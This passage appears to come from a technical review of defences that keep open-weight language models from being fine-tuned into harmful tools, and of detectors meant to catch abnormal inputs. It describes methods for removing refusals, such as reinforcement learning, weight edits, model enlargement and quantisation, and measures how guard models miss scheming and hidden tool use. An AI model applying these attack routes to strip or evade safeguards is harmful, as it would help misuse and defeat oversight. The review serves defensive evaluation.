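The unprotected model lost its refusals and kept its ability, which is what a fail-safe design has to prevent. Under the three weaker attacks, which used lower learning rates, the SEAM model mostly kept refusing, and its ability declined but mostly survived. In the terms of Sandia's thermal race, neither the refusals nor the capability failed. Under the two strongest attacks, the capability failed first, and the model produced only strings of commas and short words such as "to" and "the".

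SEAM did slightly less well on four newer models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% while its ability is above 30%. By that rule, SEAM failed in two of the 20 combinations of model and learning rate. One version of Llama 3 reached 17.5% harmfulness with an ability score of 40.4%, and a larger version reached 12.6% with 35.5%. These failures are mild compared with those of the unprotected versions, which scored about 78% for harmfulness under the same attacks. But they show that a model can become harmful before it loses its ability, which reverses the intended order of failure, as happened when a hot spot reached a strong link before its capacitor.

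A weak attack that used unfamiliar kinds of harmful request also succeeded by this rule. Wang and colleagues built a SEAM model with seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 11.7% while ability stayed at 49.7%. Stronger attacks with the unfamiliar categories damaged the model much as before.

The trap also works only against changes that resemble harmful training. A known method of editing the weights directly, which removes refusals without fine-tuning on harmful answers, worked almost as well on the SEAM model as on the unprotected one. Such an edit doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so the developer has no reason to expect it to harm general ability. Adding a second kind of refusal training reduced the edit's success considerably but did not stop it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to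 Simple Attacks* (2026) reports independent tests of both SEAM and TAR, which the next section discusses.

### A simulated step and an irrelevant answer

SEAM shapes the model's gradients so that they work against an attacker. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead train the model for how it should behave after an attacker has changed its weights. They had tested two methods that remove harmful knowledge from a finished model, and found that about 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning undid most of the protection. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which those methods leave intact, and conclude that a defence should remove that ability as well.

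At each step of its training, CTRAP calculates where one step of harmful fine-tuning would take the weights:

θ′ = θ − α *g*(h)

It then adjusts the real weights θ so that a model at θ′ would predict one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the input. A second term trains the model at θ to behave normally. The developer hopes the model will work with its weights unchanged but begin to collapse as soon as someone moves them in the harmful direction.

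Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on 500 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time without a defence and 11.3% of the time with CTRAP. One sample answer from the CTRAP model began with three sensible words and then repeated "error" to the end. CTRAP kept harmful answers below 3% when the attack used 300 examples or fewer, so its protection weakened somewhat as the attack grew.

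The protection also depended on the size of the simulated step, α. In a smaller test, 2.2% of answers were harmful with α = 0.1, compared with 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1. Yi and colleagues suspect that a step of the wrong size simulates a real attack poorly. A developer has to choose α before release, without knowing how the attacker will train.

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler method that needs no second gradient. It pairs about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. A request for help with bullying a child might be paired with a short biography of a novelist. An attacker who later trains the model to give harmful answers has to make these good answers less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this damages the model's ability to write good answers in general.

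In tests on a chat version of Llama 2, harmful fine-tuning cut the protected model's score on a broad knowledge test from 47.0% to 29.3%. After an attack with 100 examples, none of its answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80% for the unprotected model. The defence was weaker on a version of Llama 2 without chat training, where 18.1% of answers still received that rating.

In the theory behind SDD, Chen and colleagues prove that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general ability under certain conditions in a simplified model of what a network learns, but they do not prove that real models meet those conditions. Harmful fine-tuning makes a biography less likely as a reply to one harmful request, but it isn't obvious why that should stop the model from writing biographies when a user asks for them. General ability did fall in their experiments, but the results give a developer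 little basis for predicting when it won't.

### Rewards instead of examples

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD assume that the attacker trains the model to copy harmful answers. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, which requires harmful requests but no harmful example answers. The model writes several answers to each request, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

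Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Buncher* that reinforcement learning removes refusals more thoroughly than training a model to copy harmful answers, and does less damage to the model. They tested a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights on harmful questions that need expert knowledge. Before any attack, it answered 15% correctly. Training it to copy harmful answers raised this to at most 52%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 65% and barely changed the model's mathematical ability.

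Reinforcement learning also got past the earlier traps. After it was applied, the same model with SEAM gave harmful answers to 72% of the requests in one test, compared with 79% for the unprotected version. The SEAM model also answered 53% of the expert questions correctly, so it had not collapsed. This is probably because SEAM opposes the gradient produced by training on a fixed set of harmful answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses a gradient computed from the model's own answers.

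The first of Token Buncher's two parts makes the model extremely certain of its refusals. Reinforcement learning works by favouring some answers over others, so it has nothing to favour if every attempt is the same refusal. Feng and colleagues show that the length of the attacker's gradient is at most *C*√*H*, where *C* is a constant and *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next words. The gradient therefore shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain.

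The second part is for attackers who get past the first. On a harmful request, training puts 99% of the probability on the next word of the refusal and spreads the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. This noise is too small to notice in normal use. If an attacker pushes probability away from the refusal, that probability tends to go to random words as well as harmful ones, and the answers turn into gibberish. Feng and colleagues call this link between the defence and the model's abilities a "fail-safe mechanism".

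Across three models and four kinds of reinforcement learning, the protected models gave harmful answers at most 2% of the time, compared with 43% to 86% for the unprotected ones. Requests disguised as role-play or invented scenarios raised the protected models' rate to about 14%, until the researchers added some of these requests to the defensive training. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who first trains the model on harmful answers can still restore a harmful tone, though the model loses some ability. They suggest adding SEAM's trap to cover that case.

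### What the trap costs in ordinary use

A mechanism that breaks a model when its weights are tampered with is no use if it also makes the model unreliable in normal use. In tests by Wang and colleagues, SEAM lowered Llama 2's general ability score by less than one percentage point. Some newer models lost more. The score of the larger Llama 3 version fell from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

Feng and colleagues measured far larger side effects. In their tests, SEAM cut the Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 89.4% to 36.4%, and CTRAP cut it to 60.2%. SEAM also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered from 98% to 60%. Wang and colleagues, however, had found that SEAM slightly reduced needless refusals on Llama 2.

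Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Slight damage shows up sooner in mathematics problems, which need a chain of correct steps, than in multiple-choice questions, which need one correct letter. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate for each of the newer models, whereas Feng and colleagues used the default settings for every rival method. Researchers have little reason to carefully tune the methods they compare with their own. A developer should still expect to tune SEAM for each new model and to check long answers as well as short ones.

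### Could harmless retraining set it off?

In the hospital example, the contractor only wants a model that drafts appointment letters. If a trap went off during that work, the hospital would lose both the letter drafting and the summaries of patient notes.

The experiments suggest that harmless retraining is unlikely to make a protected model collapse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM models on film reviews, news, mathematics, medicine, law and other subjects, and the models scored at most about two points below the unprotected model, and sometimes above it. They also trained one on 2,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its general ability rose slightly. CTRAP, SDD and Token Buncher models also went through harmless retraining without collapsing.

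The worked example suggests why. If the contractor takes a step along the benign gradient instead of the harmful one, the benign loss falls by 0.04 and the harmful loss rises by 0.032. Ordinary retraining should therefore push the model further from harmful answers, as long as appointment letters produce gradients like those of the developer's examples.

The SEAM experiments don't settle whether the trap helps when harmless retraining accidentally wears away a model's refusals, which is what the hospital most needs to know. When Wang and colleagues retrained both models on purely ordinary examples, the unprotected one kept its refusals too, so SEAM had no erosion to prevent. The contractor's training doesn't look like the attacks that the trap responds to. If a set of letters did erode the refusals without following the harmful gradient, general ability would probably survive, and the model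 would be left with its dangerous ability and no limit on it.

A few harmful files among the hospital's letters might not make the model break either. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the SEAM model kept its full ability and its harmfulness rose only to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. This is a good outcome for the hospital, although the model resisted the harmful training rather than breaking.

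The trap is more likely to go off by mistake if legitimate work resembles the harmful examples. Suppose the hospital's security team retrains the model on real attack programs so it can recognise them. If the developer had put similar programs in the harmful set, the retraining could ruin the whole model, including its ability to summarise patient notes.

The large overlap between flaw-finding and ordinary programming also causes a problem for the developer. SEAM needs harmful and ordinary examples that are different enough for their gradients to point in opposite directions, but the gradients on these two kinds of text will tend to point the same way. Nobody has shown that a developer can change this without damaging the model's ability to program.

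### Melting points and trained relations

A good weak link is a part that the weapon cannot work without. Self-destructing models meet this condition fairly well, because tampering breaks their general ability to use language, and a model without that ability can't explain how to attack a pump.

A capacitor fails at its material's known melting point, whatever started the fire, whereas a SEAM model breaks because training on a few thousand examples left two gradients pointing in roughly opposite directions. No known law requires the gradients to stay that way when the attacker uses different data, a different training method or a direct edit. SEAM's defense failed, for example, against reinforcement learning.

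Developers therefore have to learn how the trap behaves mostly from trials. The trials so far cover models of up to 14 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues say they have yet to test SEAM on very large ones. Designers can predict how these methods will behave from an understanding of how they work better than they can with plain refusal training. The gradient argument explains why a first step away from the released weights should damage the model, but the explanation gets weaker with each further step.

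Like a melted capacitor, a collapsed model in one sense stays broken. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a ruined SEAM model with 10,000 examples and 50 times the computation of the original attack. Its ability score rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%, so anyone who wanted a working model would do better to start with a different one.

An attacker can replace a collapsed model with a copy of the original weights and try again, which isn't possible with a burnt warhead. Each collapse costs the attacker one training run, which may be a few dollars for a model of this size, and the next run can use a lower learning rate, other data or reinforcement learning. The trap would have to work against every method that the attacker can afford to try. Making the loss permanent requires something that the attacker can't copy, such as a self-erasing hardware key, which a later section discusses.

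## Do tamper-resistance defences hold under independent testing?

Independent testers have got past nearly every defence they have tested against deliberate tampering. Some defences help against harmless changes to a model, such as retraining it on appointment letters, although the evidence is thin. A fair comparison with Sandia's design principles starts with these harmless changes, because the principles are meant for accidents.

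### Ordinary retraining

Most of these tests measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores a model's answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. To score close to 1, an answer must comply with the request and be specific and convincing. A model's score is its average over many requests, so 0.3 could mean it answers about a third of them fully or all of them vaguely. The grader can also give credit to an answer that looks like harmful instructions but contains nothing usable.

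Two of the nine kinds of tampering in TAMPERBENCH retrain the model on harmless data. Hossain and colleagues measured an average harmfulness of 0.35 for an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 after these two. Each result is the worst of 40 trials, so a contractor who retrains the hospital's model once would probably do less damage.

Harmless data could have this effect for several reasons. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists studies suggesting that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that a model drifts back towards what it learned from its much larger pretraining data. None of these explanations requires anything harmful in the new data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound.

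*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a simple calculation on its internal activations can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A monitor that reads those activations might therefore still detect harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

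The most encouraging result on accidents comes from an experiment that was not mainly about defence. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, wanted to know which weights a model uses to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from a version of the model that no longer refused, and gave each weight *w* the score

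*I* = *w* × *g*

where *g* is the gradient of the model's error on those answers. To first order, setting *w* to zero changes the error by −*I*. A strongly negative score therefore marks a weight that the model needs in order to write such answers. Orgad and colleagues left alone any weight that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the rest of the high-ranking ones to zero. This is called pruning. It removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or at most about 80,000 out of 8 billion.

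They then retrained normal and pruned models on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and measured harmfulness:

| Model | Normal | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

In the smallest model, this is close to how a weak link fails. Retraining may still wear away the refusals, but by then the model has already lost much of its ability to write a harmful answer. The benefit was much smaller in the largest model, which is a bad sign for even larger models. But Orgad and colleagues advise against reading much into differences between models, because they did not optimise the settings for each one.

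Pruning made the models more cautious, and they refused more harmless questions about money. It also left most of the underlying knowledge in place. When Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on 30 harmful examples, most of the harmful behaviour came back, though some answers had the right form but no usable content. They describe their results as insight rather than a deployable defence.

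It's unclear whether pruning would affect the hospital model's ability to find flaws. The harmful weights were easiest to separate in models with extensive safety training, which suggests that the method works on whatever a model has learned to refuse. A model that checks pump code for the security staff has not learned to refuse that task. In a control experiment, Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities in the same way.

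Another defence, CRL, extends circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. Hossain and colleagues found that CRL reduced average harmfulness after retraining on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference under deliberate attack, where the average was 0.85 with or without it. Testing only against deliberate attacks would therefore miss CRL's modest benefit against accidents.

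### Compression

Suppose the hospital's IT department wants to run the model on a cheaper machine and compresses it by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each original weight to the nearest one. Quantisation involves no training, and people routinely do it to open-weight models.

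Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can undo unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model forget something. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to also preserve the model's general ability. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. That knowledge came from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, so the experiment did not show directly that dangerous knowledge would return.

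The cause is simple arithmetic, which *QUAIL* (2026) sets out. With *N* bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (*w*(max) − *w*(min)) / 2ᴺ

If the weights run from −1 to 1 and *N* is 4, Δ is 0.125. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. Both round to 0.25, so the compressed model has the same weight as if the unlearning had never happened. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.008, and the two values stay different.

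Unlearning often changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers use low learning rates to avoid harming the rest of the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports a typical change of around a millionth per weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, while the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values is about 840 times as large. In its tests, every method that trains the weights in the usual way let some forgotten knowledge return.

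Other recent results are less bleak. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method that showed no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge after compression to 4 or 8 bits, including on questions about hazardous knowledge, though 4-bit compression reduced the model's general ability somewhat. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression had mixed effects. The unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 out of 100, while its score on the books fell from 30.9 to 25.5.

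One remedy is to change fewer weights by larger amounts. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes finding the small set of weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and requiring each change to exceed a minimum size, so that rounding can't erase it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports a large gain in robustness from perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights. Developers can check the minimum size before release and explain from the rounding formula why it should work, which is closer to Sandia's approach than most of the evidence in this field. But a minimum size guarantees only that the unlearning will survive a particular kind of compression, and the unlearning may have been poor to begin with.

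Another approach redirects the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this held up well under compression. In a separate test on hazardous cybersecurity questions, the method reduced a model's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, about the level of guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than one point. But the weights still contain the hazardous knowledge, so the limit disappears if someone runs the model without the extra software.

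Compression therefore remains a hazard for unlearned models, but an avoidable one. The hospital's supplier should test the compressed version as well as the original. Data filtering avoids the problem, because a model that never learned the material has no earlier weights containing it that rounding could restore.

### An early warning about the tests

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in 2024 and described it as the first method to withstand tests as rigorous as theirs. Qi, Wei and colleagues soon retested it in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), along with RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the two defences were said to resist.

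Both defences failed after minor changes to the tests. The original RepNoise experiments presented the training examples in the same order each time, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, it succeeded in some of the runs. Using different training software or slightly rewording the test questions could also change the conclusion.

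Security depends on the worst of the five runs, because an attacker can keep trying. Qi and colleagues therefore urge developers to make narrower claims. They point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can plan around that figure, but a hospital can't do the same with a defence described only as "tamper-resistant".

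### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

TAMPERBENCH gives every model the same tests to prevent this sort of disagreement. Hossain and colleagues applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences built in by other researchers. They counted only results within the 10% cap on lost ability.

None of the 21 models stayed safe under all nine tampering attacks. Each model's worst score was above 0.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering doesn't always account for most of a high score, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering.

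TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst result 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, the test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Making a model worse at everything could also make it safer, so much of TAR's advantage may come from its lower general ability.

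Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and added them to three models. Four, including the self-destructing method SDD, left average harmfulness under deliberate attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models trained to follow instructions. Two others badly damaged the Llama models without making them much safer. The researchers used each defence's published settings, which may not have suited the new models.

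They checked that possibility for two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, by tuning them against a much weaker attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. This resembles an accident in which a few bad files end up among the contractor's letters. Tuning helped, but unevenly:

| Defence and model | Undefended or default setting | After tuning |
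|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The same tuned defences still ended at 0.82 or higher under a full-strength attack. These methods can therefore give a careful developer useful protection against light, mostly accidental contamination, but they do almost nothing against a determined person.

Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues tampered with undefended models of 32 and 70 billion weights, and both reached scores of at least 0.86, so size alone offered no protection. Whether a defence gets stronger or weaker as models grow is a separate question, and the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that nobody had rigorously studied it at the time. The answer matters because the compute an attacker needs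 depends on both the compute per training step, which rises with model size, and the number of steps, which could rise or fall.

### Training for longer

Most developers test a defence against a fixed amount of harmful training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the attacker keeps going. They first reviewed fifteen defences and found that each one used at least one of four basic training objectives:

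| What the developer trains for | Examples | When the protection may run out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that survive small disturbances to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | The attacker moves the weights further than that |
| Activations with no useful information about harmful requests | RepNoise | Further training rebuilds the information |
| Good behaviour after a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack outlasts the simulated one |
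| A link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD | The link weakens as the weights change |

In every case, the developer prepares for a limited range of attacks, and nothing maintains the protection after release. Adding more simulated steps doesn't solve this, because the attacker chooses a training budget after the developer has stopped.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during the run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520.

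"All 72" overstates how badly the defences did, because it counts an increase of 0.022 the same as one of 0.520. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

VAA was the exception on one model, Zephyr. It trains a model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr, which has 7 billion weights, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 with VAA, but the defended model started with a general ability score of only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 before falling back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is roughly the level of guessing,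 so an attacker would have little use for the final model.

CTRAP was designed to cause this kind of collapse in general ability, but on Zephyr it mostly didn't. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. CTRAP's original tests used up to 500 harmful examples, far fewer than these runs did.

Tests that look at a model only before and after an attack can miss the dangerous stage in between, when the safeguard is gone but the ability remains. An attacker who saves copies along the way can keep the best one, even if the model later collapses. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into one score. *TamperTest* also reports failures in existing defences.

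In their 72 runs, Zloczower and colleagues tested each combination only once, with one harmful dataset and one kind of training, and they tested nothing from the second row of the table. The six defences they tested did not include TAR or SEAM. By their argument, SEAM should also give way under longer training, but when SEAM's own developers tried a very long, slow attack, the model collapsed. No independent group has yet settled that point. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* shows a more basic problem: people can get past SEAM, and to a lesser degree TAR, without training the model at all, so nothing triggers SEAM's protective collapse.

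### A limit on slowing the attacker down

These experiments leave open whether a better defence of the same kind might succeed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that defences that work by slowing down harmful training cannot give security against a capable attacker.

They first show how to slow training by increasing the curvature of the loss. Training adjusts the model in steps that reduce its loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots the low point, so the largest safe step is about 1/*L*, where *L* measures the sharpest curvature. Raising *L* a millionfold forces the attacker to take steps a million times smaller. Changes that small can be lost to rounding, and larger steps break the model.

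The SpecDef method raises the curvature by multiplying part of the effect of some weights by a large number α and adding a layer that cancels the multiplication. The model gives practically the same answers as before, and its scores on general tests moved by no more than about one point. Applying the change before release takes less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. In tests on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, training collapsed at every learning rate tested once α was large enough.

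Earlier defences did much worse in the same tests. At the highest learning rate, nine of them lasted 20 to 66 training steps on average before the model scored above 60% on hazardous biology questions. Data filtering lasted about 126 steps. Several defences that had looked strong at a very low learning rate failed quickly at a higher one.

The theorem shows that an attacker can weaken this protection by enlarging the model. Making it about *k* times larger can reduce the multiplier to its *k*th root. If α is a million, doubling the model's size cuts the multiplier to 1,000, and tripling it cuts the multiplier to 100. The resources the attacker needs grow in proportion to the size of the enlarged model. The developer can't prevent this by choosing a bigger α, since squaring α only doubles the *k* that the attacker needs.

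A gaming computer could undo SpecDef on a small model. Rosati and colleagues applied the defence throughout a model with 360 million weights. Undoing it required four to ten times as many weights, depending on α. At the top of that range, training needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. For the largest open-weight models, a tenfold increase would exclude most hobbyists but not a government.

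The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The defence works only by changing how fast training makes progress.
- The inputs are of limited size, and the parts of the network between the weight tables don't amplify signals without limit. Standard language models roughly satisfy this.
- The attacker can change the released model freely and knows enough to recognise and reverse the defence.

The theorem doesn't cover a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, since an attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. It also doesn't obviously cover SEAM, which tries to make harmful training damaging to the model as well as slow. Rosati and colleagues suggest turning to encryption and secure hardware for real guarantees. They also exclude attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, since no change to the released weights could stop them.

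The defence works better against accidents, because nobody would enlarge a model tenfold by mistake. If α is large enough, a contractor using ordinary settings would ruin the model, including its ability to find flaws. Compression would ruin it too, since Rosati and colleagues found that simple quantisation immediately made their protected models numerically unstable. But some values of α can make harmful training faster. In one test, a multiplier of 1,000 let the model reach a high harmfulness score in about 33 steps, compared with 293 without protection, because the sharper curvature also produced larger gradients.

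Of the defences tested here, SpecDef with a large α is most like a part with a known melting point, because its designers can say in advance why ordinary retraining will break the model. But it responds to all retraining in the same way. Retraining on the contractor's appointment letters would destroy the model as surely as retraining on attack programs, so the method suits only a hospital that never needs to retrain its model.

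## Can a system recognise abnormal inputs and switch a capability off?

Traps in a model's weights don't help with the hospital's garbled log file, because a strange input doesn't change the weights. Handling it requires a safeguard that acts while the model is running. The usual proposal is software that detects an abnormal request and then disables the dangerous capability or stops the model.

A warhead's weak link needs no detector, because the heat of a fire disables it. A detector adds a step that can fail. If it misses an abnormal input, the capability stays on. Designs that rely on a detector therefore do badly on the test of whether the dangerous capability is off by default. Their value depends on how often the detector misses abnormal inputs, how often it raises false alarms, and what happens after an alarm.

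### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how far it is from the data the developer used in training, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. One common score for language models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the text's *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*(*N*), the perplexity is

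exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A page of corrupted characters would score far higher.

Another score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the model's internal activations. The developer records them for many normal conversations and calculates their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. A new input with activations *a* then has the distance

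√((*a* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

With only one activation, this would be the number of standard deviations from the mean.

It is hard to test such detectors fairly, because commercial models have already seen most known kinds of misbehaviour in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got round this by training their own guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe, on deliberately restricted data. They then tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from that data. They set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations would raise an alarm. The table gives the share of bad conversations caught by a guard model with 9 billion weights, including four of the seven unfamiliar kinds:

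| Conversations | Guard model alone | With both scores added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, of a familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Prompts designed to get past refusals | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming by the model | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar kinds | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The detectors helped a small guard model do at least as well as one about 20 times larger without them. But even together they missed more than half of the unfamiliar failures and nearly all of the insecure code, the category closest to the hospital's flaw-finding. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works poorly when only a few tokens are odd, because it averages over the whole conversation. One corrupted line in a long log could be missed for the same reason.

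Five guard models together caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than one alone. They tended to make the same mistakes, so they were not independent in the sense Sandia's engineers use.

An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's normal data cut this to 7.6% without reducing the share of bad conversations it caught. This fix takes little effort, but it requires knowing in advance to expect Swahili. The hospital's forty-year-old pump code would probably set off the same kind of alarm until someone added examples of it.

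### Ten thousand false shutdowns

Abnormal inputs are rare, so even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are abnormal. Its detector catches 99% of the abnormal ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the normal ones, which is far better than anything in the tests above. The numbers of alarms are

- true: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

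Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The 1% rate that Feng and colleagues used would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 10,099 alarms, the checking would take almost 1,700 hours. People also become less vigilant when a process rarely requires them to act, as *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt machines, points out. Staff who find nothing wrong a hundred times in a row will be tempted to raise the threshold or turn the detector off, much as the Air Force bypassed a strong link that got in its way.

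Checking each alarm with a second detector could reduce the number of false alarms. If the second detector also caught 99% of abnormal inputs and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the false alarms, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently of each other, which was not true of the five guard models.

The disruption from false alarms also depends on what each alarm switches off. If every alarm shut down the hospital's whole model, the summaries of patient notes would stop too often for anyone to tolerate. If an alarm switched off only flaw-finding, and only for the request that triggered it, one normal request in a thousand would lose an ability that most requests never use. A developer who can separate the dangerous ability from the rest can therefore use a much more sensitive detector.

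### What normal data can teach a detector

A developer has plenty of normal inputs to learn from but no sample of the abnormal ones that nobody foresaw. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when normal data alone are enough. Suppose that a fraction α of the inputs in use are abnormal. A detector's overall error rate is

*R* = (1 − α) × *R*(normal) + α × *R*(abnormal)

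where *R*(normal) is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags and *R*(abnormal) is the share of abnormal ones that it misses. Detection is learnable if some training method gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest possible *R*, given enough normal data, for every kind of normal and abnormal input under consideration.

No method can reliably recognise abnormal inputs if they can be anything at all, because some may look the same as normal ones. Suppose a hospital's system sometimes produces half-empty log files on ordinary days and sometimes after a disk failure. Whether such a file should switch the capability off depends on how common these files are in each situation, but normal data don't show how common they are after a disk failure. Two hospitals could therefore have identical normal data but need opposite decisions, and a method that learns only from that data would treat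 them the same and get at least one wrong.

Detection can be unlearnable even when no input could be both normal and abnormal. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second impossibility result, which covers many detectors of limited complexity. For one standard type of neural network, they showed that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A language model's possible prompts are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to help in practice. A later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), found similar limits for a measure that depends only on how well a detector ranks inputs. Choosing a better threshold therefore would not avoid these limits.

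Detectors can still be useful. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when abnormal images differ clearly from normal ones in subject and style. They recommend designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting a universal one.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is slightly more optimistic. It allows any detector and lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. But if every abnormal input is more than a known distance τ from every normal one, the detector can use the rule of accepting an input only if it is within τ of some normal example. This rule never accepts an abnormal input, and its false alarms become rarer as the normal examples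 accumulate.

A detector of this kind fails closed, and its designers can explain why, but they have to know the distance τ. Nobody knows of such a distance for prompts, and changing a few words can turn a request to repair a flaw into a request to exploit it.

### Abstaining, with a guarantee

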